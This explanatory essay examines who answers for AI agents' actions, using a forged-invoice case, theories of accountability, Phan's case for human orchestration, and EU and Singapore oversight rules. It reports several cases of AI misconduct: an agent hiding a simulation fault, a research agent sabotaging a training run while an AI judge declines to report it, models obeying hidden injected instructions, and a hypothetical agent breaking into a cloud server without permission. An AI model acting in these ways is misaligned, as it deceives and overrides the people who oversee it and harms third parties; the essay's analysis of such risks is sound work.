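# Human orchestration as the accountable architecture for AI agents, and what could replace it

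## What it means for a person to answer for an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an account. With an ordinary chatbot, a person writes a prompt, reads the reply and decides what to do next. An agent runs that loop without the person. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes software that constructs the prompt, calls the language model, interprets the response and triggers the next action. Agents can also hand work to one another in a chain called an agentic pipeline, where, for example, one agent searches and another checks what the first found.

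Companies, courts and regulators still expect a person to answer for what AI agents produce. One way to meet that expectation is human orchestration, in which a person divides the work among agents, judges what they return and answers for the outcome. But "answering for" an outcome can mean having made the decision, having checked it, having been on duty at the time, or simply having to pay.

### An agent that handles invoices

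Software already does much of the ordinary office work of paying suppliers. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in the company's Business Central software. The agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and dates, and looks for the sender in a list of suppliers, first by tax registration number and then by name and address. It suggests which account to charge and drafts a purchase invoice, but does not post the invoice to the books until a person approves it.

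Suppose a wholesaler runs Microsoft's agent alongside a second agent that takes the finished invoices and orders the bank transfers, a step Microsoft's agent does not perform. Together the two agents form a small pipeline. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems, and the company that built the agents is the developer. A criminal copies an invoice from a packaging firm that has supplied the wholesaler for years, changes the bank account number and emails it in. The first agent recognises the packaging firm and drafts an invoice for €40,000. The second agent pays it, and a month later the real packaging firm asks why it hasn't been paid.

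The case is invented, but the weakness is plausible. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* lists anomaly detection and matching invoices to purchase orders among the features the agent does not support. A good forgery in a familiar format might well produce a clean draft, and a person would have to notice the account number.

### Four things a person can be doing

The wholesaler's finance manager *directs the work*. She decided that agents should handle invoices, chose the mailbox, and set the permissions and the amount above which a payment needs her attention. This is the orchestrator's role, and much recent writing assumes that people will move into it. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed 23 studies and concluded that software engineers are shifting from writing code to specifying, coordinating and verifying what agents write, while accountability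 stays with the engineer. That is mostly a claim about what the job ought to become, and it does not establish that one person can judge the output of many agents.

A clerk may *approve each action* before it takes effect. This is the strict meaning of "human in the loop" (Bandara and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for people who orchestrate agents). Microsoft calls this person an agent supervisor, and considers creating a new supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice risky enough to require approval every time. A supplier record that the agent creates stays blocked until a person releases it. Microsoft says staff usually telephone the supplier's finance department before they approve a new supplier and its bank account, and that in many places an audit requires the call. In the wholesaler's case nobody would make that call, because the packaging firm was already on the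 list.

The value of an approval depends on how long the reviewer spends on it. Microsoft's agent handles up to 500 invoices a day. A single clerk who approved all 500 in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, would make the review even less reliable.

*Watching* is a different job from approving. A person "on the loop" sees the system run and can intervene, but the payment goes through unless she does. Microsoft's agent has a side panel that shows its progress and its reasons, and users can stop a task at any point. A clerk's job can also shift from approving payments to watching them with little notice, while her title and screen stay the same. In Microsoft's overview, the supervisor's review of the invoice details depends on the settings and on the agent's confidence in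 its suggestions, and Microsoft plans to eventually make some steps optional that are compulsory in the public preview.

Finally, someone can be *liable without having looked* at the work. The wholesaler's owner may never have opened the accounting system, but she still bears the loss through her company. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that institutions often hold someone accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because that party has the money to pay, can give an explanation or is at the top of the hierarchy.

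In a firm of three people, one person may fill all of these roles. In a larger firm, different people fill them, and a statement such as "a human is responsible for every payment" can be true of one role and false of the others.

### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition comes from the study of public administration, particularly Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a way to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable to anybody. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who owes the explanation and justification, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor may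 then face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation and include rewards.

Neither transparency nor control meets this test, though both can pass for accountability. A company can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it. The timeline that Microsoft's agent keeps of its own steps would be useful to a forum, but there is no accountability in Bovens's sense if nobody has the job of reading it and asking about it. When the finance manager caps the agents' payments at €50,000, she controls them in advance, but nobody has explained their actions to anyone.

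Bovens also argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. This requirement is difficult to apply to AI agents because an agent can produce an explanation on request, but a long-standing view holds that only humans can bear consequences. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that expresses this view: "a computer can never be held accountable".

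A forum also has to find the right actor, which is hard in any large organisation because so many people contribute to a decision. Bovens lists four ways to deal with this. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or call the person at the top, who then deals with her subordinates. It can make any one member answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by what he or she contributed, which he considers morally the best method, though it requires the most investigation. A pipeline involves even more people, some of whom work for the developer, and lets them offer a convenient excuse such as "the agent paid it". Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 list of barriers to accountability, describe this habit of blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor.

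Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. Sometimes it depends on fault, as in negligence, where a party fell short of the standard set by its profession or position. Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* defines strict liability as liability "without fault" and gives harm from products as the common case. A party can have liability without accountability, or the reverse. An insurer may reimburse the €40,000 without owing anyone an account of how the payment happened, while the clerk who approved it may have to explain her decision but pay nothing.

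Moral responsibility, the third idea, is about whether someone deserves blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) identifies three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could know what might follow from her act, and was free to act otherwise. The clerk meets the first condition because she could have rejected the forged invoice. It is less clear whether she meets the other two. If the screen displayed a matched supplier and no warning, she may have had little reason to suspect anything, and if her manager expected 500 approvals a day, she had little freedom to go slowly. One can reasonably blame her less than the manager who set the pace and still require her to explain what she saw.

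### The responsibility gap

In an influential paper, *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that in some cases nobody deserves the blame for harm a machine causes. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, the operator relies on that specification, and responsibility passes from manufacturer to operator along with control. But neither can predict what a machine that keeps learning in use will do, so Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold either of them responsible if it causes harm. A human checker for every machine would close this gap, but he thinks that if such checkers were available, nobody would need the machines.

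The obvious reply is that the wholesaler could not foresee this particular wrong payment but could foresee that some payments would be wrong. Microsoft warns customers that the agent's supplier matches can be inaccurate. Matthias anticipated a similar argument and rejected it. He writes that knowing how often a machine errs is no guarantee against the error and so does not settle who is responsible. This seems too strict. Employers know that some of their clerks' payments will be wrong, and we blame an employer who knows this and arranges no checks. That leaves a narrower responsibility gap, in which there may be no one to blame for the individual payment even where someone is to blame for how the firm set up its payments. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together. Strict liability shows why it helps to separate them, since a legislature can decide who pays without first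 finding anyone at fault.

### Four questions, and the forged invoice

Four questions distinguish these ideas in a concrete case: who could have stopped the act, who must explain it, who pays, and whose behavior changes afterward.

Who could have stopped the €40,000 transfer depends on how people were involved. If a clerk approved each payment, she could have stopped it. If she only watched, she would have needed to have the panel open between the draft and the transfer, which might be seconds apart. If nobody approved or watched, the last person able to prevent the loss was the finance manager, who could have set a rule, perhaps months earlier, that a changed account number halts the payment. The developer could also have built in such a rule. The owner, who bears the loss, had no practical chance to stop this transfer.

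The finance manager must explain the payment to the owner, and the company must explain it to its auditor and to the packaging firm. These explanations depend heavily on records. Microsoft's agent works under its own user identity, so the company can at least distinguish the agent's actions from a clerk's in its books. But Microsoft stores the prompts and responses for only 20 days, to help with support requests, and the packaging firm complained after a month. The manager might still be able to tell the auditor what the agent did, but have much less evidence of why.

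The wholesaler pays first, since it has lost €40,000 to the criminal and still owes the packaging firm €40,000. Whether it can recover anything from a bank, an insurer or the developer depends on contracts and local law. Cooper and colleagues are not optimistic about developers, because another barrier on Nissenbaum's list is "ownership without liability", by which she meant the software industry's practice of disclaiming responsibility in its terms of service.

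Accountability concerns past conduct, but Bovens observes that it also affects future conduct, because people who expect a bad judgement adjust what they do. The clerk will probably telephone the next time an account number changes, the finance manager may lower the payment limit, and the developer may add anomaly detection if enough customers complain or leave. The agent's behaviour changes if someone alters its instructions or permissions. It may also change as its data changes, since Microsoft's agent draws on past invoices and accounting decisions. This could make matters worse, because the forged invoice stays in the history as a normal, properly paid one until someone corrects the books.

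One attentive clerk who approves each payment is part of the answer to three of the four questions, which is much of the appeal of keeping a person in the loop. Without her, something else has to supply those answers. One possible replacement is an auditable autonomous pipeline, which would act without approval but keep an audit trail, a record of what the system did, when and on whose authority. Another is to place liability on other parties, such as the developer, the deployer or an insurer, whether or not anyone there looked at the payment. The third is an AI agent that bears consequences itself. It would need to be able to anticipate losing something it values and to act more carefully because of it, an ability one can call consequence-bearing capacity.

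## The argument for keeping a person in charge of agents

An attentive clerk can stop a payment, explain it and suffer consequences for getting it wrong. Ivan Phan's *The Knowledge Horizon* (2026) bases a general case for human orchestration on a person's ability to suffer those consequences. Phan argues that the main obstacle to full automation is no longer agents' capabilities but the lack of anyone to hold accountable in a fully autonomous pipeline.

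Phan published the paper on his own website as the third of five in the series *The Confidence Curriculum* (2026). He developed and drafted it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini criticise the drafts. The way of working he recommends comes only from his own research writing in February and March 2026. Readers can check what he writes about licences and liability against how those institutions work, but there is little evidence besides his own report for his claim that a certain method keeps a person alert.

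### Why deterrence needs a person

Phan's reasoning, set out as premises, runs like this:

1. Institutions rely on deterrence. Doctors take care partly because malpractice can cost them their licence, and company officers have reason to check the accounts they sign because securities fraud carries personal penalties.
2. Deterrence works only on someone who has something to lose, can see the loss coming and acts more carefully because of it.
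3. No present AI system fits that description.
4. Therefore any workflow with serious consequences needs a person somewhere in the chain.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about AI systems. If a regulator fines an AI agent, its operator pays, and an agent that is shut down loses nothing it was trying to keep. Phan's test is consequence-bearing capacity, which he thinks one can judge without settling questions of consciousness or guilt.

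He thinks AI systems lack this capacity for two reasons. Present models have no lasting self that could lose anything, and their training rewards confident compliance without penalising the effects of their answers on other people. He compares this with psychological research on people who know that an act brings punishment but are not restrained by that knowledge, though he stresses that the comparison is not a diagnosis. Better training might help with the second problem, but as of March 2026 he saw no credible plan for giving a model such a self.

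DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reaches much the same conclusion from his work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will let the run finish but hide a fault in the model, and may still loosen it if its operators reward finishing. A scientist who did the same would know that she could be held personally responsible. An agent can therefore predict a consequence without bearing it, and better prediction could even help it find neater shortcuts.

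One objection is that developers already punish models, in a sense, because training can adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it stops making an error. If the behaviour improves, the objection goes, it should not matter whether anything suffered. Phan replies that retraining addresses errors that have already happened or kinds of error that developers already know about. A doctor also avoids forms of negligence she has never come across, because she expects to be sanctioned for those too. Phan thinks deterrence is useful because it produces this caution in unfamiliar situations, and that AI systems lack it. He adds that the retrained model is, for practical purposes, a different entity from the one that made the mistake.

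The distinction is a good one, but Phan cites no experiment that directly tests whether AI systems lack this caution. Training can teach a model general habits as well as single corrections. A model that reliably stopped and asked in unfamiliar situations would give an institution much of what it wants from a worried doctor, even if the model felt no worry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that whoever controls an agent's computing power has leverage over it, even if the agent does not "care" or "fear" anything. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks whether agents could learn to give accounts of their conduct and demand them from others. DeBardeleben is wary of giving agents a stake in their own survival, since an agent with a strong interest in continuing to run might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

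The premise about deterrence also needs a qualification. Institutions use deterrence on people, but they make machines reliable through testing, inspection and backup systems. We hold the people and companies that design and use an autopilot accountable, rather than the autopilot itself. DeBardeleben concedes that this reply to his argument is partly right. The conclusion that a person must be in the chain still holds, but it requires rather little, since the wholesaler's owner qualifies despite never having opened the accounting system.

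### Must the liable person also judge beforehand?

Phan argues for a stronger conclusion and anticipates the obvious objection. Even if no human watches a pipeline, the deploying company's insurer pays for the harm, its shareholders lose money, and its executives may face fines or lawsuits. A critic could therefore ask why someone should also be in a position to stop the agent before it acts.

He answers by distinguishing accountability as insurance, which compensates people after a harm, from accountability as oversight, which prevents the harm or catches it early. Medicine, aviation and law require both. Insurance alone fails when following the rules costs more than the expected penalty, because a rational company will break them and pay the penalty. Phan cites evidence that fines often fail to deter the largest firms. When a company isn't deterred, an agent in an autonomous pipeline can't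 make up for it, because the agent has no fear of punishment.

Phan's example from AI is Meta. He cites an August 2025 investigation by Reuters, which reported that the company's internal standards for its chatbots stated that information did not have to be accurate. Meta changed the most problematic provisions only after the reporter asked about them. Phan treats this as accountability after the event. But people at Meta wrote those standards in advance, presumably with jobs and reputations to lose, and judgement beforehand does not help much when the employer rewards the wrong thing.

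The distinction establishes that paying is no substitute for checking, but not that the checker has to be a person. Phan values human orchestration because it combines an evaluation before the act with someone who suffers if the evaluation is bad, but the person who suffers doesn't have to be the one who evaluates. In the case of the forged invoice, a freeze on changed account numbers would have been more reliable than a tired clerk. Deterrence would still work on the finance manager, who would have something to lose if she left that rule out.

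DeBardeleben's remedy is closer to this. He would separate the process that proposes an action from those that review, authorise, carry out and later audit it. Sensitive actions would need independent approval from a human or another system.

Phan argues against letting machines check machines, citing a proof by a researcher named Mason that a monitor with access only to a model's text cannot reliably tell honest output from a plausible fabrication. Adding more monitors of the same kind does not help, because they have no information that the first one lacked. Phan concludes that human orchestration is the only available way to detect such failures. This doesn't follow, because a clerk who reads only the draft invoice has the same limitation. She does better when she telephones the supplier because she gets information from outside the pipeline. A program could sometimes get such information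 too, for example by checking with the bank whether the name on the account matches.

I think the argument supports a weaker claim than Phan's.

Before an agent takes a consequential action, something should check the action against information the agent did not supply, and a person with something to lose should be accountable for the quality of that check. Requiring that person to judge every action needs a further reason, most naturally that the decision depends on considerations nobody can write down as a rule in advance. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) quotes a practitioner who insists on human validation before an agent changes the settings of machinery. Practitioners in the same study also said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision.

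### Authors and licence holders

Phan ran into a small version of the problem when he wanted to credit Claude as a co-author of the first three papers in his series, because it had helped develop the thesis, design experiments and draft the text. Medical journal editors and the main professional bodies in computing and engineering do not accept AI systems as authors. An author has to defend the work's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, retract the work if errors come to light, and accept the damage to their reputation if the work proves negligent or fraudulent. Phan therefore described what each AI system contributed and named himself as the sole author.

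The epilogue to the series, *The Symbiont Hypothesis* (Phan and Claude, 2026), does list Claude as an author, on the grounds that it is a speculative essay outside the main evidential sequence. This broadly fits Phan's argument, since he relaxes the rule where less depends on someone answering for the text. It also shows that the rule needs someone to enforce it. On his own website, Phan faces little of what Bovens calls a forum. Readers can criticise him, but no editor can make him retract.

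Professional licences have stronger enforcement. Phan describes a licence as an agreement with the public in which the holder promises to exercise judgement, bear liability and submit to discipline. A disciplinary body can end a doctor's or lawyer's career. An operator can withdraw an AI system from service, but that amounts to switching it off. AI can therefore support licensed work, but a human still needs to sign off on it.

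Licences come closest to combining liability with judgement, because the holder promises to judge the work as well as to pay for mistakes. Authorship combines them less reliably, since an author can be accountable for an analysis she barely checked. Even a licence only gives its holder a reason to check the work, and the clerk who approves invoices usually has no licence to lose.

### Making the agents disagree

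Phan argues that a person's signature means little if they have stopped paying attention, and he expects this to happen to people who only approve finished outputs, even though they are legally responsible. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that as an automated system becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice and are less able to step in when it fails. He also cites a trial in which physicians with training in AI still followed flawed AI advice.

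His alternative is adversarial orchestration, in which agents disagree and a person must resolve the disagreement. Suppose the wholesaler is choosing a packaging supplier for a three-year contract. The finance manager divides up the decision, chooses an agent for each part, and gives the agents different stances. One drafts a recommendation, another criticizes it, and a third reframes the question, perhaps by asking whether two suppliers on shorter contracts would be safer. The drafting agent recommends the cheapest firm, and the critic points out that this firm has just lost its largest customer. The manager must decide how much that risk matters to her business, and she is accountable for the choice.

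Phan thinks the structure of the task matters more than the time spent on it. Someone who reviews a single output for two hours may be less engaged than someone who spends fifteen minutes settling a dispute between two agents. He counts dividing up the task, judging quality, resolving conflicts and spotting unusual cases as real orchestration, but not watching a dashboard or ticking a compliance box.

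The method depends on the agents having something to disagree about. Phan's evidence comes partly from the first paper in his series, which tested whether instructions hidden in documents could make models leave information out of a summary. Twelve of seventeen model configurations complied. When he instead asked the models whether a document was trustworthy, some that had complied noticed the manipulation. He infers that a different question can bring out knowledge a model already has, and that models from different companies add further differences. However, he ran as few as two trials per condition and calls the finding exploratory.

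All this costs money, because several agents do overlapping work and a person then spends time on their disagreements. Phan therefore restricts the method to high-stakes, low-volume work such as medical diagnoses, legal opinions and regulatory filings, where an undetected failure would cost much more than the arbitration. He excludes support tickets, routine data processing and automated content moderation, which he expects to get lighter approval, sample audits or review after the fact. The wholesaler's 500 invoices a day would also be excluded. Phan's argument applies to all consequential work, but his design covers only part of it. He concedes that human attention fades most in the high-volume work it leaves out.

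The agents may also fail to disagree. Models trained on similar data, with similar incentives to be agreeable, can drift towards consensus. While Phan was outlining the paper, all three of his AI systems converged on the same structure. Claude later combined the other two models' competing suggestions, and both endorsed the result with small refinements. Phan could not tell whether they had recognised a sound proposal or were going along with it. During work on an earlier paper, Gemini, whose role was to strengthen and integrate ideas, once returned praise with no criticism. ChatGPT, whose role was to cut and demand evidence, was less prone to this.

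Phan responded by starting each review in a fresh conversation and telling the models that rigour, not agreement, was helpful. The reviewers then independently made the same structural criticisms, and he takes this as evidence that the changes worked. But he also says he cannot interpret agreement between models. More tellingly, a human engineer from outside the project found overstated claims of novelty and a misleading description of a mechanism in the first paper. Neither AI reviewer had raised these problems, but both acknowledged them once they saw them.

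DeBardeleben describes a worse failure in Anthropic's simulated experiments. A research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He recommends giving reviewers different information and authority as well as different models. When the agents in adversarial orchestration converge, the person again has only one answer to approve, and may trust it more because three systems agree.

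### Work that is costly to check

Phan writes about consequential work in general, while Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, ask which work a company can hand to outside agents and which it has to keep under its own control. They distinguish the place where a user starts a task from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off are located. AI agents that coordinate other software make it easy to change where a user starts a task, but the accountability boundary may not move.

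Whether a company buys work from another organisation depends on two properties of the work. *Verification cost* is what it takes to find out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible. *Responsibility transferability* is the degree to which a contract, a professional rule or an operating arrangement can shift responsibility to another organisation. Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to buy the work as a component if it is easy to check and responsibility can move, but to keep the evidence, review and sign-off if either condition fails. A lawyer, for example, remains responsible for a brief she files even after someone has verified every citation in it.

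Extracting data from documents is their clearest example of a component, because anyone can compare the output with the source. An audit opinion is at the other extreme. Software can retrieve invoices and flag anomalies, but the opinion has no standing without an evidence trail and an accountable auditor. Many tasks can be divided between agents and people. For example, an outside agent can score a supplier's risk, while named people in the company decide whether to approve the supplier.

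The forged invoice shows how easily a company can put work in the wrong category. The wholesaler's agent read the account number correctly, and a comparison with the PDF would have confirmed it. But nobody could tell from the PDF whether the account belonged to the packaging firm. The reading was easy to check, but paying safely required a telephone call, and the pipeline treated the two as one task. Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when companies put decision rules into informal instructions to agents, with no owner, version history or test. If the finance manager types her payment limit into a prompt and later leaves the company, her successor may not know that the rule exists.

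They argue that in accountable work, an output that nobody can defend is of little use, however good it is, whereas Phan asks whether an agent can fear a penalty. Under their theory, an organisation can keep control of the evidence and sign-off while outside systems do much of the computation, so a person doesn't have to approve every action.

Hydari and Muzaffar also expect the boundary to move. Better tools make work easier to check, while certification and insurance make responsibility easier to transfer. They cite automated investment advice, which developed under the existing rules for registered advisers. A serious failure can move the boundary back by revealing that work is harder to check than anyone had noticed. These predictions come from a conceptual theory, which they illustrate with chosen examples but have not tested on data.

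### Letting the AI call the person

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses Phan's arrangement. An AI system divides up the work, tracks progress and calls on a person when needed, much as an agent calls a search engine. The paper builds on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that collaboration often worsens results on tasks where AI outperforms people. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because people still coordinate the work.

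The AI keeps a profile of what the person can contribute: capabilities such as creative judgement, information such as private preferences, and authority over decisions that need her responsibility or permission. It breaks the task into steps, decides at each step whether it or the person should act, and feeds her answer back into the plan. Tang and colleagues state that calling a person a "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce her authority or responsibility.

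Thirty-two people tested the design, half by planning trips and half by writing story outlines. Each person worked once with the AI in the lead and once directing an ordinary assistant. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same tools and time limits. When the AI led, accuracy on the travel plans rose from about 73% to 87%. An automated quality score for the stories rose from 58.6 to 68.4, and independent human raters also preferred the stories written with the AI in the lead. Participants reported less mental effort in story writing, but the drop in travel planning was not statistically significant.

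This is some evidence that people need not coordinate the work to contribute to it well, but it is much weaker evidence about accountability. The sessions lasted fifteen minutes, the stakes were low, and the comparison was with an ordinary assistant, not anything like adversarial orchestration. Participants rated the AI-led version higher for clarifying responsibilities and permissions, but nobody had to answer for a ruined trip, and some felt "carried along" by its guidance.

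An AI coordinator also decides what the responsible person gets to see. In the forged-invoice case, it would have called the clerk only if it had recognised that something needed her authority, and the matched supplier gave it no reason to. A deployer could reduce this risk by fixing in advance which actions always require a person, as Microsoft does for new suppliers. The person would then keep her authority over those actions while the AI coordinated the work. Phan's argument is compatible with this arrangement. He says a person must be in the chain because she can bear consequences, not because she is more capable, so better results from AI coordination do not refute him. But the better those results are, the more is lost by insisting that a person coordinate everything.

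### Why Phan leaves the question open

Phan bases his argument for human orchestration on institutions as they stood in March 2026, and accepts that auditable pipelines, different liability rules or AI that bears consequences could each replace it. He also mentions compulsory AI insurance whose providers have the power to investigate. He has found no working alternative, but acknowledges that this does not prove none is possible.

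Phan's worry about the human judge is more immediate, because it could undermine the arrangement without any change in law or technology. Long use of AI systems that sound confident may weaken the judgement the orchestrator is there to supply. Phan cites experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who used AI overestimated their own performance, and infers that an orchestrator might lose the ability to notice her own decline. He thinks adversarial orchestration may slow this decline but cannot prevent it. It also does not train a successor, since junior staff no longer do the routine work through which today's experts learned.

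Finally, Phan recommends the design for professions in which it has not been tested. He is highly confident in the argument from institutions but only moderately confident that adversarial orchestration preserves expertise better than passive oversight. He writes that his own project shows that one person found the method feasible and engaging, but not that it is affordable, works at scale or is good enough where errors cause severe harm. He asks practitioners in medicine, law, finance and engineering to test whether it fits their work and whether the engagement he experienced also occurs in practice.

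## Rules that require human oversight in the European Union and Singapore

The European Union and Singapore have both set out what a person overseeing AI must be able to do. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law for uses that legislators consider high-risk. Singapore's guidance is voluntary, but the government wrote it specifically for AI agents.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. Neither annex lists paying suppliers, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's invoice agents.

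Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
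- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do, but the Act does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a person on the loop could satisfy Article 14.

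The list is better suited to systems that make recommendations than to systems that act. A recruiter can simply ignore a recommendation to reject an applicant, but nobody can undo a bank transfer to a criminal by ignoring it, and a stop button is of little use after the money has gone.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Microsoft keeps its invoice agent's prompts and responses for a much shorter time.

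Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Union says it postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule.

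A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the agent's underlying model, which developers do often, counts as a significant change.

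The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies well beyond high-risk systems. Companies that provide or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. This duty is the part of the Act most likely to affect the wholesaler's clerk, and she can expect rather little from it.

### Singapore's checkpoints

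In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body responsible for digital technology, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA starts from the position that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for the agents' actions. It also accepts that nobody can continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. Its solution is to require human approval at a limited number of checkpoints:

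- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The wholesaler's second agent makes payments, so on this advice a person should approve its transfers. That brings back the risk of hurried approvals. IMDA warns that automation bias grows when a system has been reliable, and recommends short, clear approval requests, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of the oversight.

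The May 2026 revision gives more detail on what an auditor should look for. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving actions without checking them, and very quick responses may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to write down their reasons before they approve or reject.

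These signals are useful, but a low override rate is ambiguous. If only one invoice in a thousand is wrong, a careful clerk and a careless one will both approve almost everything. A company could tell them apart by occasionally adding a forged invoice to the queue and seeing who catches it.

### The agent that broke into a server

The framework advises organisations on how to prevent harm, but does not settle who is liable when prevention fails. At its launch, the minister Josephine Teo said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's mistake, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. Four months later, IMDA published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also took part,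 and those companies have a stake in what the paper says about developers' liability.

The paper works through an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. The agent operates a computer by clicking and typing, as a person would. Y's terms state that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice keeps her name, telephone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every new task, she also tells the agent to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

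One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data. The intrusion prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Criminals use the leaked data to steal some of those customers' identities.

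The agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was a high-impact action that required Alice's permission. It then noted that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

### Duty of care

Z and its customers have no contract with Y that would cover their losses, so they would most naturally sue for negligence. They would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused a loss that was not too remote. In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the parties was close enough in law, and whether there are policy reasons against imposing one.

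IMDA's working group generally agreed that carelessness by the companies involved could foreseeably damage others. It found it harder to decide whether a company is close enough to those people to owe them a duty. Y may never have heard of Z, and if Y owes Z a duty merely because an agent could reach Z's servers, it seems to owe one to everybody on the internet. One possible answer is that companies like Y sell their agents for use at scale and are expected to keep fixing the agents' security flaws. Some members also argued that greater control over an agent brings a company closer to potential victims. Either argument would still need a limit, which the paper does not supply.

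Even where a duty exists, it is hard to say who fell short of it. The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and should have disclosed where this training was unreliable. Y should have tested for the same problems and given Alice a way to supervise the agent. The browser software company supplied a tool that worked as intended. Alice asked for confirmation in her instructions, which is probably all one can expect of a non-technical user. She could have watched the agent all night, but then it would have saved her no work. Z had taken industry-standard security measures.

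IMDA concludes that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but here the gap is in liability as well as blame.

### Foreseeability

Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee harm when they decide whether it owed a duty, and whether it could foresee that type of harm when they limit damages. They do not generally ask whether it could foresee the precise way the harm came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might never have imagined the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses, and that may be enough to make it liable.

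In Alice's case, the result depends on how broadly one describes the harm. If it is financial loss, Y could arguably foresee that an agent with a browser and a credit card would cause some. If it is loss from a cyberattack on a cloud provider, almost nobody would expect it from an assistant that books classes. The working group thought the break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation from everyday errands, which would make the loss too remote.

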